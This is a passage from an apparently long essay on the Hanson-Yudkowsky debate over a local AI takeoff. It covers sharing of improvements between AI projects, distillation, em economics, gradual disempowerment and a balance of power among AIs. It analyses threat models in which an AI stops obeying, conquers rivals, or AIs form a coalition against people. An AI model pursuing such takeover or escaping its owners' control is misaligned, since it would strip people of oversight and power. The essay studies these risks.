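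The reply is reasonable, but it makes Yudkowsky's theory very hard to test. The same history fits both Hanson's growth modes and Yudkowsky's account of better searching, so it can't be used to choose between them. Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had other data to connect his concepts to, because otherwise he didn't see how anyone could be confident in them. Yudkowsky said he used the theory only for easy questions. Whether AI would speed up research may be one of these, but it isn't easy to tell whether one project would keep the benefits, because that also depends on how well others can copy them.

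Hanson's method is hard to apply to anything that happens for the first time. Yudkowsky asked how he would have predicted human intelligence with concepts tested before humans existed, and Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence. He also put the chance that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. With that much doubt, the series cannot justify his estimate of less than 1 per cent for a single, suddenly overpowering AI. If anything justifies it, it is his observation that people copy one another's innovations.

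### After 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky both kept their main positions after their 2011 stage debate. In 2014 Hanson read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and wrote on his blog that he had the same problem with it as with Yudkowsky's view. He could accept that machines would eventually surpass people at nearly every mental task, but he did not see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could become better at improving software than everyone else combined within weeks. He argued that feedback from better software would help the others too, and that a project that hid its results would give up the income from selling them.

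Hanson thought of intelligence as a collection of many separate skills, each of which somebody has to improve. A person in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a single blacksmith forging it. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expected superintelligence to develop the same way. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

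Hanson was too pessimistic about general methods. Developers of large language models use the same general training methods to improve a wide range of skills at once, instead of building each skill separately. But Hanson has so far been right that no single company keeps these methods to itself. Several companies have used similar methods and reached nearly the same level, as their scores in the spring of 2026 showed. These companies have enormous budgets, unlike the small project Bostrom described.

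Hanson has continued to argue from "lumpiness", or how much progress comes in a few large pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that most innovation consists of many small things and that citations show no field of academic research to be lumpy. He therefore thought AI was unlikely to reach human level without much warning. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away and saw little difference between the current AI boom and earlier ones. Those two judgements look badly wrong in 2026, when AI has refuted a major conjecture in computer science and does much of the research at a leading laboratory. But his case against a local takeoff doesn't depend on them, since many projects can reach human level early and still reach it together.

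The LessWrong post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes a later version of that case. Hanson observed that recent machine learning systems were close to one another in ability and improving gradually, and that none seemed inclined to mount a coup. He thought that people who feared a sudden takeover were assuming a "lumpy conceptual essence" of being better, which he found implausible. Hanson (2022), in *Foom update*, added that people have usually waited for concrete examples before working out how to control something new. In the year 1000, nobody could have done much useful planning for cars. By that standard, waiting is no longer justified, because people can now examine AI systems that do research.

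Hanson doubts foom, but he does not expect humans to stay in charge. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson predicts artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth and that the planet's rulers will probably not be much like us. Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky about how soon this will happen and whether one machine will do it.

Yudkowsky also wrote in December 2008 that it would be "a hit against me to some degree" if programmers with only a partial understanding of intelligence pushed an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely, but something close to it has since happened. He ruled out altogether that such an AI would keep improving smoothly to the level of a very smart person and somewhat beyond, without understanding its own workings and without an intelligence explosion. AI systems now surpass experts at some tasks but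 remain poor at others, including some kinds of research judgement. A doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic could be the start of the explosion he predicted or part of the smooth rise he ruled out.

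## Whether AI systems would share their improvements

Hanson doubted a local takeoff mainly because people copy one another's innovations. In the first week of December 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated whether AIs would do the same.

### Two AIs and an apple

Yudkowsky made his case in "Permitted Possibilities, and Locality". He began by summarising the future he thought Hanson expected, and warned that he might have it wrong. In that future, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, none can do all the work alone, and they and their owners improve together.

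He doubted that the AIs would be so specialised, and compared an AI that could do only biological research to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. A human skill draws on many parts of the brain, so a machine that did biological research as well as a person would need most of a mind and could learn other jobs too.

His larger objection was to the trade. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. Even if they run the same code, their thoughts are now "effectively written in a different language". They could look at the apple together, agree that they both mean that object, and build a common vocabulary from such cases. But this takes work, and it would take far more for AIs with different designs.

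The AI programs of 2008 fitted this description. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of past games, but not what another program had already learned from them. It was easier to give the new program the games and let it learn from scratch. Cheaper computers would make relearning even easier.

Yudkowsky expected improvements in code to stay with the AI that made them, for the same reason. An AI can change its own program much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different program. He allowed that a general insight, such as a better algorithm for a common task, might be worth selling. But a buyer able to understand the insight and fit it into its own design would already be capable of AI research. This trade would keep projects level only if many such AIs existed before any of them had taken off.

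The argument leaves out human researchers. In 2008, an improvement could already spread without any trade between AIs, because a programmer could read a paper and rewrite a program. Yudkowsky's barrier applies to improvements that an AI makes to itself and that people don't see or don't understand.

Yudkowsky then argued that even if he was wrong and AIs could trade freely, people would still get none of the improvements. Nobody designed the brain for upgrades, and its neurons fire at most a hundred or so times a second. An AI that thought thousands of times faster would not spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to a person who could barely grasp it. He compared people to a country that can't receive investment or adopt new technology, and in 2013 he used North Korea as the example. A foreigner could sneak across the border and open a shop there, but only someone who cared about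 North Koreans would bother. He concluded that people would do well only if some AIs wanted to help them.

People might also profit from owning the AIs without knowing how they work, as shareholders can with a factory. They could do so only if their property rights survived, which sharing between AI projects would not guarantee.

### Hanson's standards and Lenat's encyclopedia

Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that almost every new technology first appears in a wide variety of styles and later settles on one that seems obvious. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, for example. Technologies that are only imagined vary most. Once working products appear, people learn which designs are better, users gather around the popular ones, and firms with odd standards lose out. Hanson therefore thought the incompatible designs Yudkowsky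 had seen at AI conferences were normal for visionaries who had no working products yet.

Hanson also thought that intelligence needs an enormous amount of *content*, which he defined as anything inside a system that helps it direct its attention well, not only facts such as the capital of France. Cells and economies also need a good structure, but nobody could produce a cell or an economy from structure alone. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Because content accumulates slowly, loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share enough standards to use one another's improvements.

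Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson said it does, but that it is also born with a lot of information about which patterns to look for. He added that its parents direct its attention and tell it things. An AI would likewise have to inherit much of what people had already learned.

His model for this was Cyc, a project led by Douglas Lenat, who had written EURISKO. When EURISKO ran out of useful changes to make to itself, Lenat decided that it had too little knowledge. At Cyc, his team entered common-sense knowledge by hand, as logical statements that a program could combine into chains of reasoning. They hoped to eventually enter enough for the system to read and learn by itself. In 1993, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described the result as a shared resource that many programs could use.

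This appealed to Hanson because it would end the habit of starting every AI project from nothing. It also supported his side of the debate, because if knowledge is the bottleneck, a clever new architecture will not put one project far ahead of the rest. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge even if they had to translate it into another form. Cyc was an odd model of sharing, though, since only a subset was open to the public, and Hanson mentioned complaints that it kept its work private.

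Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI with a meaningless label and seeing what the AI could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. He thought Cyc would turn out to contain some knowledge of a few simple mathematical objects and none of the world. Hanson answered that people couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they heard became a meaningless label.

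Hanson was right to distrust the test. A language model also starts with arbitrary symbols and learns a lot just from how people combine them. But it finds those relations itself in vast amounts of text, while Lenat's team had to write them down one at a time. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast and Lenat might have collected too little content or the wrong kind.

### Leaks and secrets

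On stage in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to discussing whether a laboratory should publish. Hanson said that firms in every industry try to keep secrets and fail. He argued that one team may have thirty insights its rivals lack, but the rivals have thirty others, and because all of them leak, nobody gets far ahead. He agreed that the outcome would be different if only one insight mattered.

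A member of the audience pointed out that a huge database whose parts all depend on one another is harder to leak than one key idea. If intelligence is a mass of small pieces, as Hanson pictured it, one team is unlikely to find them all first, but a team that did would have a collection that is hard to copy. Yudkowsky mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, and the worst took ten years to go out of business. He conceded on this basis that a firm with a small advantage would not quickly take over a market. The study also suggests that know-how can spread slowly even between firms that make similar things.

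Yudkowsky also thought that an organisation willing to pay for secrecy could have it, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. He asked whether any industry can punish a firm that uses what others publish but publishes nothing itself. Hanson did not name one. Without such punishment, openness may not keep projects level, because a secretive leader can read everything its open rivals release. Yudkowsky said he would prefer more secrecy in general because it would help small, concentrated groups, which made him feel "slightly better about the outcome". Four years later, the founders of OpenAI wanted more openness instead.

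By 2013 he had moved some way towards Hanson. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, and he respected the argument that designs would converge. He thought growth across many projects was "not completely unthinkable". He still expected a local takeoff, mainly because he thought the returns to reinvested intelligence would be high enough to outweigh everything else. In his deliberately extreme example, a trick produces superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it, so no rival will find it in time, however easily the two projects could have shared it.

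He added that the two outcomes might be close enough that policy could determine which one occurred. Even if open-source projects would normally keep everyone at a similar level, a well-funded project with good intentions might get far enough ahead to become a singleton.

### What moves between AI systems today

Hanson was right about convergence. Nearly all leading AI systems are now neural networks, and most use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post that scores the debate's predictions, therefore finds Yudkowsky "pretty clearly wrong" in expecting improvements to stay within one project.

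Yudkowsky's apple example is a harder case because he applied it even to AIs with the same code. The post also favors Hanson on this point. Developers can take what a network has learned from one set of images and use it for another task, or connect a language model to a network that processes pictures. They can even combine two models by averaging their weights, the numbers that a network acquires in training. The post's examples of averaging are image generators that started as the same model and then underwent different *fine-tuning*, or further training.

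Several readers thought this verdict should be reversed. One called it approximately impossible for two language models to exchange their internal knowledge. Another answered that averaging works for language models too, but only if they share their starting weights and early training. That rules out most pairs of large models, since companies usually train a new one from scratch. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same exception in 2008, for AIs deliberately built alike so that they could trade.

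A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* considers two models, one trained on text that mentions fact X but never Y, and the other on text that mentions Y but never X. There is no easy way to merge them into a model that knows both facts. It is simpler to train a model on both sets of text, much as programmers in 2008 shared their chess games and let each program learn for itself.

In practice, developers get round the barrier with *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's answers. By 2023, hobbyists were already using answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 to improve versions of Meta's LLaMA. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, then trained several of Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models on them. This made those models much better at mathematics and programming.

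Yudkowsky had thought that AIs would need a special language for sharing knowledge. Language models already have one, because they all learn to read and write human language. A model can't copy its concept of an apple into another model, but it can write a million sentences about apples for the other to learn from. This method is limited because a model's answers show only part of what it has learned, and its owner can restrict who sees them or hide the reasoning behind them. Someone who downloads open weights avoids these limits and gets the whole model, though it is usually some months behind the best.

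### Raw data and human knowledge

Yudkowsky predicted more accurately than Hanson how AI would acquire knowledge. Hanson had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would come "well before" AIs able to use random human writing. Zack M. Davis quoted this prediction in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), which criticised Yudkowsky's claims to foresight. The opposite happened, as language models learned from ordinary text and the leading ones do not need Cyc.

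They are also general. One model can write a contract, debug a program and explain a proof, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's whole mind than to the specialists he attributed to Hanson. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had simpler architectures and generalised more than he had expected. He took this to mean that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view had been. The scoring post reports finding no clear prediction in the debate that simple architectures would generalise widely.

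The simplicity that Yudkowsky counted in his favour also weakens his case for a local takeoff, because rivals can copy a simple recipe more easily than an intricate one. They can't copy computing power as easily. In 2008 he guessed that a mind about as capable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. According to one reader of the post, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a system on a standard image-recognition task 44-fold between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold.

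Hanson was right that AI would need an enormous amount of knowledge from people, but wrong about how it would get it. Language models learn from text that contains much of what people have written down, and developers choose the mixture with great care. Google's paper on PaLM 2 credited 18 people with work on data and fewer with work on architecture.

Yudkowsky's best evidence on the other side was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that surpassed every human Go player by learning only from games against itself, without any human strategy. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to work without much content. A Go program can also generate unlimited, perfectly accurate practice games from the rules alone. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a game with hidden information, first learned from records of human games.

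### Scoring the debate

The 2023 post scored each prediction by asking whose followers the following fifteen years would have surprised less. The table gives its main results.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AIs easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
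| Will one project's improvements help the others? | Seldom | Yes | Hanson |
| What drives progress most? | Algorithms | Content and computing power | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Little, with the right architecture | A great deal | Unclear |

It concluded that Hanson did a little better overall. The third row is doubtful for the reasons its readers gave, and without it the two men are about even. Davis warned that such judgements are very subjective, since people can easily explain afterwards why an event fitted their view. Hanson and Yudkowsky seldom said what observation would prove them wrong, or by when.

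Paul Christiano also gave each side some credit in his comments on the post by Jotto999. He thought Yudkowsky had been much better on how soon AI would matter and how general it would be. But he said the debate had been about whether a small group could take over the world, and AI had become a field of billion-dollar projects. In his view, many laboratories had roughly equally good approaches, and most of the difference between them came from how much each was willing to spend.

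Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He estimated that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3, and he expected teams of ten to keep producing some of the most advanced work. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still thought small groups would remain within about a year of the leaders.

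### What publication can add

Whether a discovery helps a rival depends on two things that the debate often ran together: whether the rival can use it, and whether the rival would have learned of it anyway. Suppose that rivals could use a share *p* of a project's improvements if they knew about them, and that they would learn a share *q* of these without any publication, from leaks, departing employees or their own research. If the project publishes everything, its rivals gain an additional

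p × (1 − q)

of its improvements. If p is 0.1, publication adds at most a tenth, even when the project would otherwise have kept every secret. If p and q are both 0.9, it adds only 0.09. But if p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, it adds 0.63.

In Yudkowsky's 2008 picture, p is low because AIs with different designs can't use one another's improvements. In Hanson's, p is high because designs converge, and q is high because secrets leak. A laboratory's decision to publish would make little difference in either picture. If the improvements that transfer most easily also leak most easily, so that q equals p, publication adds p(1 − p). This is greatest when p is one half, so openness matters most somewhere between the two pictures.

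Improvements in today's AI vary in how useful they are to rivals and how easily they can be kept secret. The general idea behind a new training method is easy to use and hard to hide, so publishing it mostly saves rivals some time. Practical knowledge, such as which mixture of data to use, leaks more slowly and may not suit a rival's model. A trained model's weights are useful to anyone with the hardware to run them and stay secret unless somebody steals them, so releasing them helps others a great deal. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that the company thinks some of its research is also useful to others and still secret.

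The value of q may fall as AI systems do more of the research. Employees now take ideas with them when they change jobs, and they talk to friends at other companies. A laboratory whose AIs made most of its discoveries could keep those AIs from leaving or talking to outsiders, and its rivals would then depend much more on what it chose to publish.

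## What a multipolar outcome would be like

If discoveries spread quickly enough, no project pulls ahead and several powers remain after machines surpass people. Bostrom devoted chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* to this possibility. He assumed that machines can do almost any human job cheaply, that they arrive quickly, and that governments regulate them lightly but protect property. Most people and machines in such a world could end up poor, even if no one wished them harm.

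### Copying and wages

Bostrom began by comparing human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, and people kept more of them, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s. Machines have so far mostly been like the plough for human workers, raising what a person can produce and earn. A machine that can do the entire job is more like the tractor, because an employer can compare its price directly with the worker's wage. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of the chapter for Grace's reading group, the human wage would then fall to about the price of the machine, which may be less than a person needs to live.

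Suppose people earn $10 an hour, and a brain emulation does the same work but costs $1 an hour to run. Its owner makes a profit of $9 an hour and therefore runs another copy, as does everyone else who has an emulation. As copies fill the available jobs, employers can offer less. Running another copy is still profitable at $5 an hour, and even at $1.10. Owners stop adding copies only when the wage falls to $1 an hour, the cost of running one. If cheaper computers later cut that cost to ten cents, the wage falls to ten cents too.

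A standard formula in economics, in which output is proportional to K^0.3 × L^0.7, shows who gains. K is capital such as land, buildings and machinery, and L is the number of workers, counting both people and emulations. Workers receive 70 per cent of all income and owners of capital 30 per cent, roughly the historical division that Bostrom cites. If K stays fixed, the wage is proportional to L^−0.3, so it falls to a tenth of its old level once L has grown by a factor of 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150, which takes only about eleven doublings. The table shows, on the same assumption, the wage and the income of someone whose shares in K paid $1 an hour at the start.

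| Size of the workforce | Hourly wage | Hourly dividends |
|---|---|---|
| As before | $10 | $1 |
| 10 times larger | $5.01 | $5.01 |
| 100 times larger | $2.51 | $25.12 |
| 2,150 times larger | $1 | $215 |

The income of a worker who owns these shares rises from $11 to $216 an hour, while that of a worker with no shares falls from $10 to $1, so the second worker starves if food and shelter cost $3.

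Not every share would do so well. A firm that owns emulations would make large profits at first, but competition would remove them as the wage approached $1. Owners of things that nobody can copy cheaply, such as land and minerals, would keep their gains. This is a problem for the hope that giving everyone AI would give everyone power. A company with the only emulation could limit the number of copies, hold the wage near $10 and keep the difference. If anybody could download the emulation, customers would get cheaper goods instead, but owning a copy would give nobody an income, because its wage would only cover its running cost. Grace's post quotes one remedy, in which the government would buy every citizen a portfolio of shares at the age of 18.

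The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Grace also quotes, thought that smart machines would always complement some people. Those who worked well with the machines would become extremely rich and pay others to be their coaches, companions and personal servants. Grace found it hard to imagine a person earning more than a machine costs once the machine can do everything. Both could be right if some customers insist on a human. Bostrom allowed for this, since people already pay extra for handmade things. Similarly, the number of horses in the United States later recovered to nearly 10 million because richer Americans took up riding for pleasure.

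### Malthus and the machines

Copying can also exhaust any fund that supports the poor. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population can grow faster than output, which pushes incomes down to subsistence. On the economics site Econlib, Bryan Caplan calls this model a "colossal failure" for biological people, but accepts that it would work for minds that can be copied like software. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explained that the model had failed for two centuries because most people do not want as many children as possible, and children take many years to grow up. An upload that wanted descendants could copy itself immediately, and every copy would be an adult. Bostrom thought such a population might double in days.

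Suppose the number of minds doubles every week, the economy doubles every year, and everyone gets an equal share of output. After ten weeks there are 1,024 times as many minds but only 14 per cent more output, so each share is about 1/900 of its original size. Settling other planets would only postpone the problem. As one of Grace's readers pointed out, the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and an exponentially growing population eventually outgrows it.

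The trouble comes from the common pool, because if parents have to pay for their own copies, a cautious family can stay rich while a reckless one becomes poor. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, Grace's post on the next part of the chapter, proposed treating all copies of one person as a single "citizen unit", with one vote and one basic income however many members it had. Others asked what would protect a copy from the rest of its unit, and how relaxed units would defend their property against units that devoted everything to competing. The proposer assumed an authority that could enforce the law on everybody, and another participant replied that this leads back to a singleton.

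Bostrom imagined that biological humans might become "idle rentiers" who live meagrely on savings or state support, unable to afford the anti-ageing drugs and other advances around them. Grace thought this unlikely, because people with some capital would do quite well as long as they kept it and their own numbers did not grow too fast.

But most of the population would be digital, and its welfare might matter more than the welfare of the few remaining humans. Employers could copy people who love work or would agree to do it unpaid. They could also make a copy for one short task and then delete it, which in a sense kills a person. Bostrom could not tell whether such workers would be happy. They would be free of injury and illness, and employers would probably select enthusiasts, but their happiness would last only if it helped their work or at least did not hinder it.

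### What competition removes

Bostrom had worried about this since his 2004 essay, where he asked whether evolution will keep producing things that people value. In one of its scenarios, uploads stop doing their own arithmetic because a specialist program does it more cheaply. Later they outsource language, and finally the decisions about their own lives. Uploads that keep these abilities lose business to those that don't. The result could be a rich and enormously capable network of mental modules with no conscious beings in it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared such a society to a Disneyland without children. In another scenario from the 2004 essay, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because jokes, love and music don't make money.

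He did not predict either outcome. He admitted that keeping abilities together in minds of roughly human size might be most efficient, if a language module works well only with a mathematics module made to fit it. He aimed to show that past progress does not guarantee future progress. Even if life died out on 99.9 per cent of all inhabited planets before producing intelligence, every intelligent observer would look back on a long record of success on their own planet.

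A small difference in efficiency is enough to drive the process. Suppose that beings who value leisure, whom Bostrom calls "eudaemonic agents", own 99 per cent of all wealth and increase it by 5 per cent a year. The rest belongs to beings who only compete, and whose wealth grows by 6 per cent a year. After about 485 years each group owns half, and after another 485 the competitors own 99 per cent. If these growth rates were daily, the first stage would take about 16 months. The process does not require the eudaemonic agents to die out, and they would grow richer throughout. Bostrom would still consider this a disaster, because most of the universe's resources would go to beings whose lives contain little of value.

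Shulman's argument about colonists who postpone their pleasures applies here too, but only if the race ends and the colonists keep their values while they wait. Bostrom doubted that people could preserve their values for so long, because learning and new combinations of modules can change a mind even when every copy is perfect.

Art and play might survive as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit because it is a burden to carry. Bostrom thought advanced beings would need such displays less, because they might reproduce without mates and could hire auditors to certify their qualities. One of Grace's readers asked why men don't already woo women with an accountant's certificate of their wealth, fitness and social skills. Grace answered that the first man to try it would look weird, which suggests that a wasteful custom can persist even when a more efficient substitute exists.

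Bostrom gave three reasons why a free market would not be enough, even though people who care about eudaemonic lives could spend their own money on them. The competitors might steal the money or change the laws in their own favour. Values might drift, as described above. And many people might want such lives to exist in the distant future while each left the expense to somebody else. He proposed taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds, but a country that did so alone would fall behind the others, so he concluded that only a singleton could make the policy last.

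Scott Alexander, who would criticise OpenAI's plan a year later, popularised this kind of argument in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". He took the name Moloch, a god who demands child sacrifice, from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and used it for competition that makes everyone give up something they value. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers run one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches his off earns $999 and leaves the others with $699, and they have the same reason to switch off theirs.

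Alexander argued that people have kept much of what they value only because competition has been incomplete. It was limited by spare resources, by what workers' bodies could endure, and by people's occasional coordination. Technology could weaken the first two limits, and he hoped that a friendly superintelligence would provide the coordination. In *Ascended Economy?* he imagined companies without human workers or owners building a vast, efficient and "utterly pointless" economy, though he added that he had probably gone too far.

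The fish farm example shows that a temptation exists, but not that people always give in to it. Real fishing communities often agree on rules and punish people who break them. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argued more generally that ethics pushes people to coordinate, and that neither tendency is guaranteed to be stronger. Beren Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk given in December 2025, goes further. It can hardly be true that competition always destroys human values, since they came out of Malthusian competition. But it produced them in creatures that reproduced slowly, could not read one another's minds and had to do their own thinking. AIs might share none of these limits, so the human case is weak evidence about how competition would affect them.

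### Hanson's defence of the em world

Hanson accepted most of the economics but not the pessimism. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he predicted that selection would favour uploads who value life even when it is hard or short, and that they would multiply until wages fell. This would happen even if most people refused to live this way, because the few who agreed could supply all the copies employers wanted. But total wealth would rise, so everyone could gain if society accepted the uploads or, at worst, taxed them.

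His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes that world in detail. Ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities and spend most of their time working, usually in virtual reality. Many think far faster than humans. Firms copy whole teams that work well together, and delete most copies after a short task. Typical ems have a subjective age of 50 or more, when their productivity peaks. They earn close to subsistence. In a comment on a 2016 review also titled *The Age of Em*, a commenter who is apparently Hanson guesses that ems typically live about 10 per cent above subsistence, which would be $1.10 an hour in the earlier example.

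Hanson did not think such lives were bad. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), he argued that near-subsistence income has been normal for most of history and that poor ems would not suffer hunger or pain. On Grace's forum, in the discussion of the chapter, he said that an em's body and surroundings could look luxurious, since virtual luxury costs little. Somebody replied that an em who enjoyed the view would lose its job to one who did not notice it. Hanson answered that luxurious surroundings need not be distracting.

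He also warned against judging descendants by the standards of the present. Foragers despised the way farmers lived, and farmers despised industrial life. He asked people who reject the em world to study it carefully first, as parents should study a child's life before disowning the child. He allowed that some might still reject it and be right about their own values. This request is fair if somebody is there to enjoy the life in question, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's worry about minds that are not conscious and so have no point of view to study.

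Caplan's main objection was that the copies would be enslaved. In July 2016 he argued on Econlib that humans would at first control which brains they copy and where the copies wake up, and that humans feel little empathy for beings unlike themselves. Slave owners in the past had one selfish reason for restraint, which was that they could not tell how much a worker could do. Copying would remove that reason, because an owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death to find out how well they can perform, and then demand as much from all the others.

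In the forum discussion, Hanson denied that a low wage resembles slavery and pointed out that workers near subsistence have little left for an owner to take. That answers the financial part of the objection, but an owner might still want obedience, and an em that cannot refuse an experiment or its own deletion is worse off than a free one with the same income. Hanson's optimistic view of the em world therefore depends on law at least as much as on wages.

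Humans would also depend on law in a multipolar outcome. In Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, they live comfortably on the margins of a society of ems (emulated minds) because they own part of an economy that grows very fast. On Econlib, Caplan agreed that humans who own land, capital and robots would live far above subsistence, while the robots would earn only enough to subsist. Hanson expected ems to respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep peace among themselves. In a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", he asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. He argued that they would look for one whose inhabitants obey the law, rather than one whose inhabitants are weak and stupid.

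However, a small and distinct group can be easy to expropriate, and rulers have often done this without abandoning property rights for everyone else. Hanson's forecast also covers only the age of em, which he expected to last perhaps a year or two by human clocks, though the fastest ems would experience it as many centuries. Property that survived that long would seem remarkably durable to them, but humans would still have most of their lives ahead of them.

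### How many powers could become one

A multipolar outcome might also become a singleton later, and Bostrom's chapter describes several ways this could happen. In one, brain emulations come first and probably then invent a superintelligent AI that is not a copy of anybody. This *second transition* would be another takeoff, in which one project could gain a decisive advantage. One of Grace's readers suggested that constant population growth could delay it by leaving nobody with capital to spare for research. Emulations now look unlikely to come first, but the same reasoning applies if power stays balanced among AIs of today's kind until someone invents a much better kind.

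Copies could also form very large and loyal groups, as Shulman had suggested in 2008. Each member might accept deletion for the sake of the rest, and the group could restart members from a saved version before their loyalties drifted. Such a group could staff an army or a secret police with little fear of mutiny. Copies that are reset every week would have little time to become rivals, as twins can over a lifetime, so Hanson's objection that even twins quarrel applies poorly to them.

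By contrast, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* argues that the familiar picture of a single titanic mind is almost certainly wrong, and compares the growth of AI with earlier major transitions in evolution. The comparison supports both sides, because when single cells joined into animals, intelligence became the work of many parts, but the cells lost their independence.

Conquest might become more attractive too. According to the essay *Paths to singleton*, conquest is seldom worthwhile among humans because fighting uses up a lot of resources and the most valuable resource is often the other people, who produce much less when enslaved. But an AI far stronger than each of its rivals could defeat them one at a time with few losses. It could then run copies of itself on their computers and use everything it captured as well as the previous owners did.

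Finally, the powers might unite by treaty. They would save what they would have spent on arms races, and Bostrom thought AI could make a treaty easier to enforce, for example if the parties jointly built a machine whose only goal was to uphold it. His 2004 essay describes how war could lead to the same result. Rival coalitions bid for allies, and new technology lets an ally commit itself permanently. Some eudaemonic agents join the winning side and are safe from then on, because the victors cannot break the agreement. Humans could be among them, but only if they had something to offer while the coalitions were still bidding.

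### Losing influence without a takeover

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued in the paper "Gradual Disempowerment" that humans could lose control of their future even if no AI ever seizes power. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of laws and elections, and partly because these institutions cannot work without people. Companies need employees and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas spread only if people repeat them.

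AI could remove the need for people one job at a time. A company that handed more decisions to AI would outperform one that did not, and a state that drew its revenue from automated industry would depend less on its citizens' goodwill. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of their rulers tax people lightly and rarely listen to them. As people lost influence in one area, they would also lose it in others. For instance, automated companies could spend their profits on lobbying, and persuasive AI could turn voters against the rules that protect them. Each step might look sensible to whoever takes it. Kulveit and his colleagues thought that people could eventually become unable to meet even their basic needs, and that by then they could not reverse the process.

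This argument implies that Bostrom's rentiers could become poor for political as well as economic reasons. The shareholder with $216 an hour has a secure income only while the state protects her shares, and in a fully automated economy the state would have less reason to care whether she objected if it stopped.

Several researchers doubt that people would lose their influence if each AI faithfully served its owner. Their reply builds on what Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption in a 2019 essay. Under this assumption, a person with an obedient AI could use any plan for gaining influence that an equally capable AI without human values could use with the same resources. People who start with most of the world's wealth should therefore be able to keep most of it. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, made a similar objection when the paper appeared. Obedient AIs could also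 warn their owners about what was happening long before it was too late.

Christiano's assumption protects people roughly in proportion to what they own. A person who has lost her wage and owns nothing lacks the resources to copy anyone's strategy. The assumption also holds less well if winning requires sacrifices that only humans mind, such as poisoned air or a childhood spent in a bunker. Warning people about a harm does not remove their incentive to cause it. Every fish farmer in Alexander's example knows that the lake is filling with waste, and an honest adviser would still tell each one that he would earn more by switching off his filter. The advisers could help the farmers write an enforceable agreement, but each farmer would have to want one and sign it while the others still needed his consent.

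## Whether AIs could hold one another in check

An obedient AI can advise its owner and make deals for her, but it may be unable to protect her from somebody else's AI that has stopped obeying. Many people who hoped for a multipolar outcome, including OpenAI's founders, expected other AIs to stop such an AI through a *balance of power among AIs*, in which several AIs of similar strength keep any one of them from dominating. In his paper on openness, Bostrom called this idea "quite problematic" as an argument for publishing AI research.

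A balance that protects people has to meet at least five conditions:

- The AIs are roughly equal in power and stay that way.
- Defence is not much weaker than attack.
- The AIs do not all fail at once.
- They do not form a coalition against people.
- Someone can enforce rules on them.

Rough equality might be enough to protect the AIs from one another. People need the rest of the list as well.

### Keeping the AIs equal

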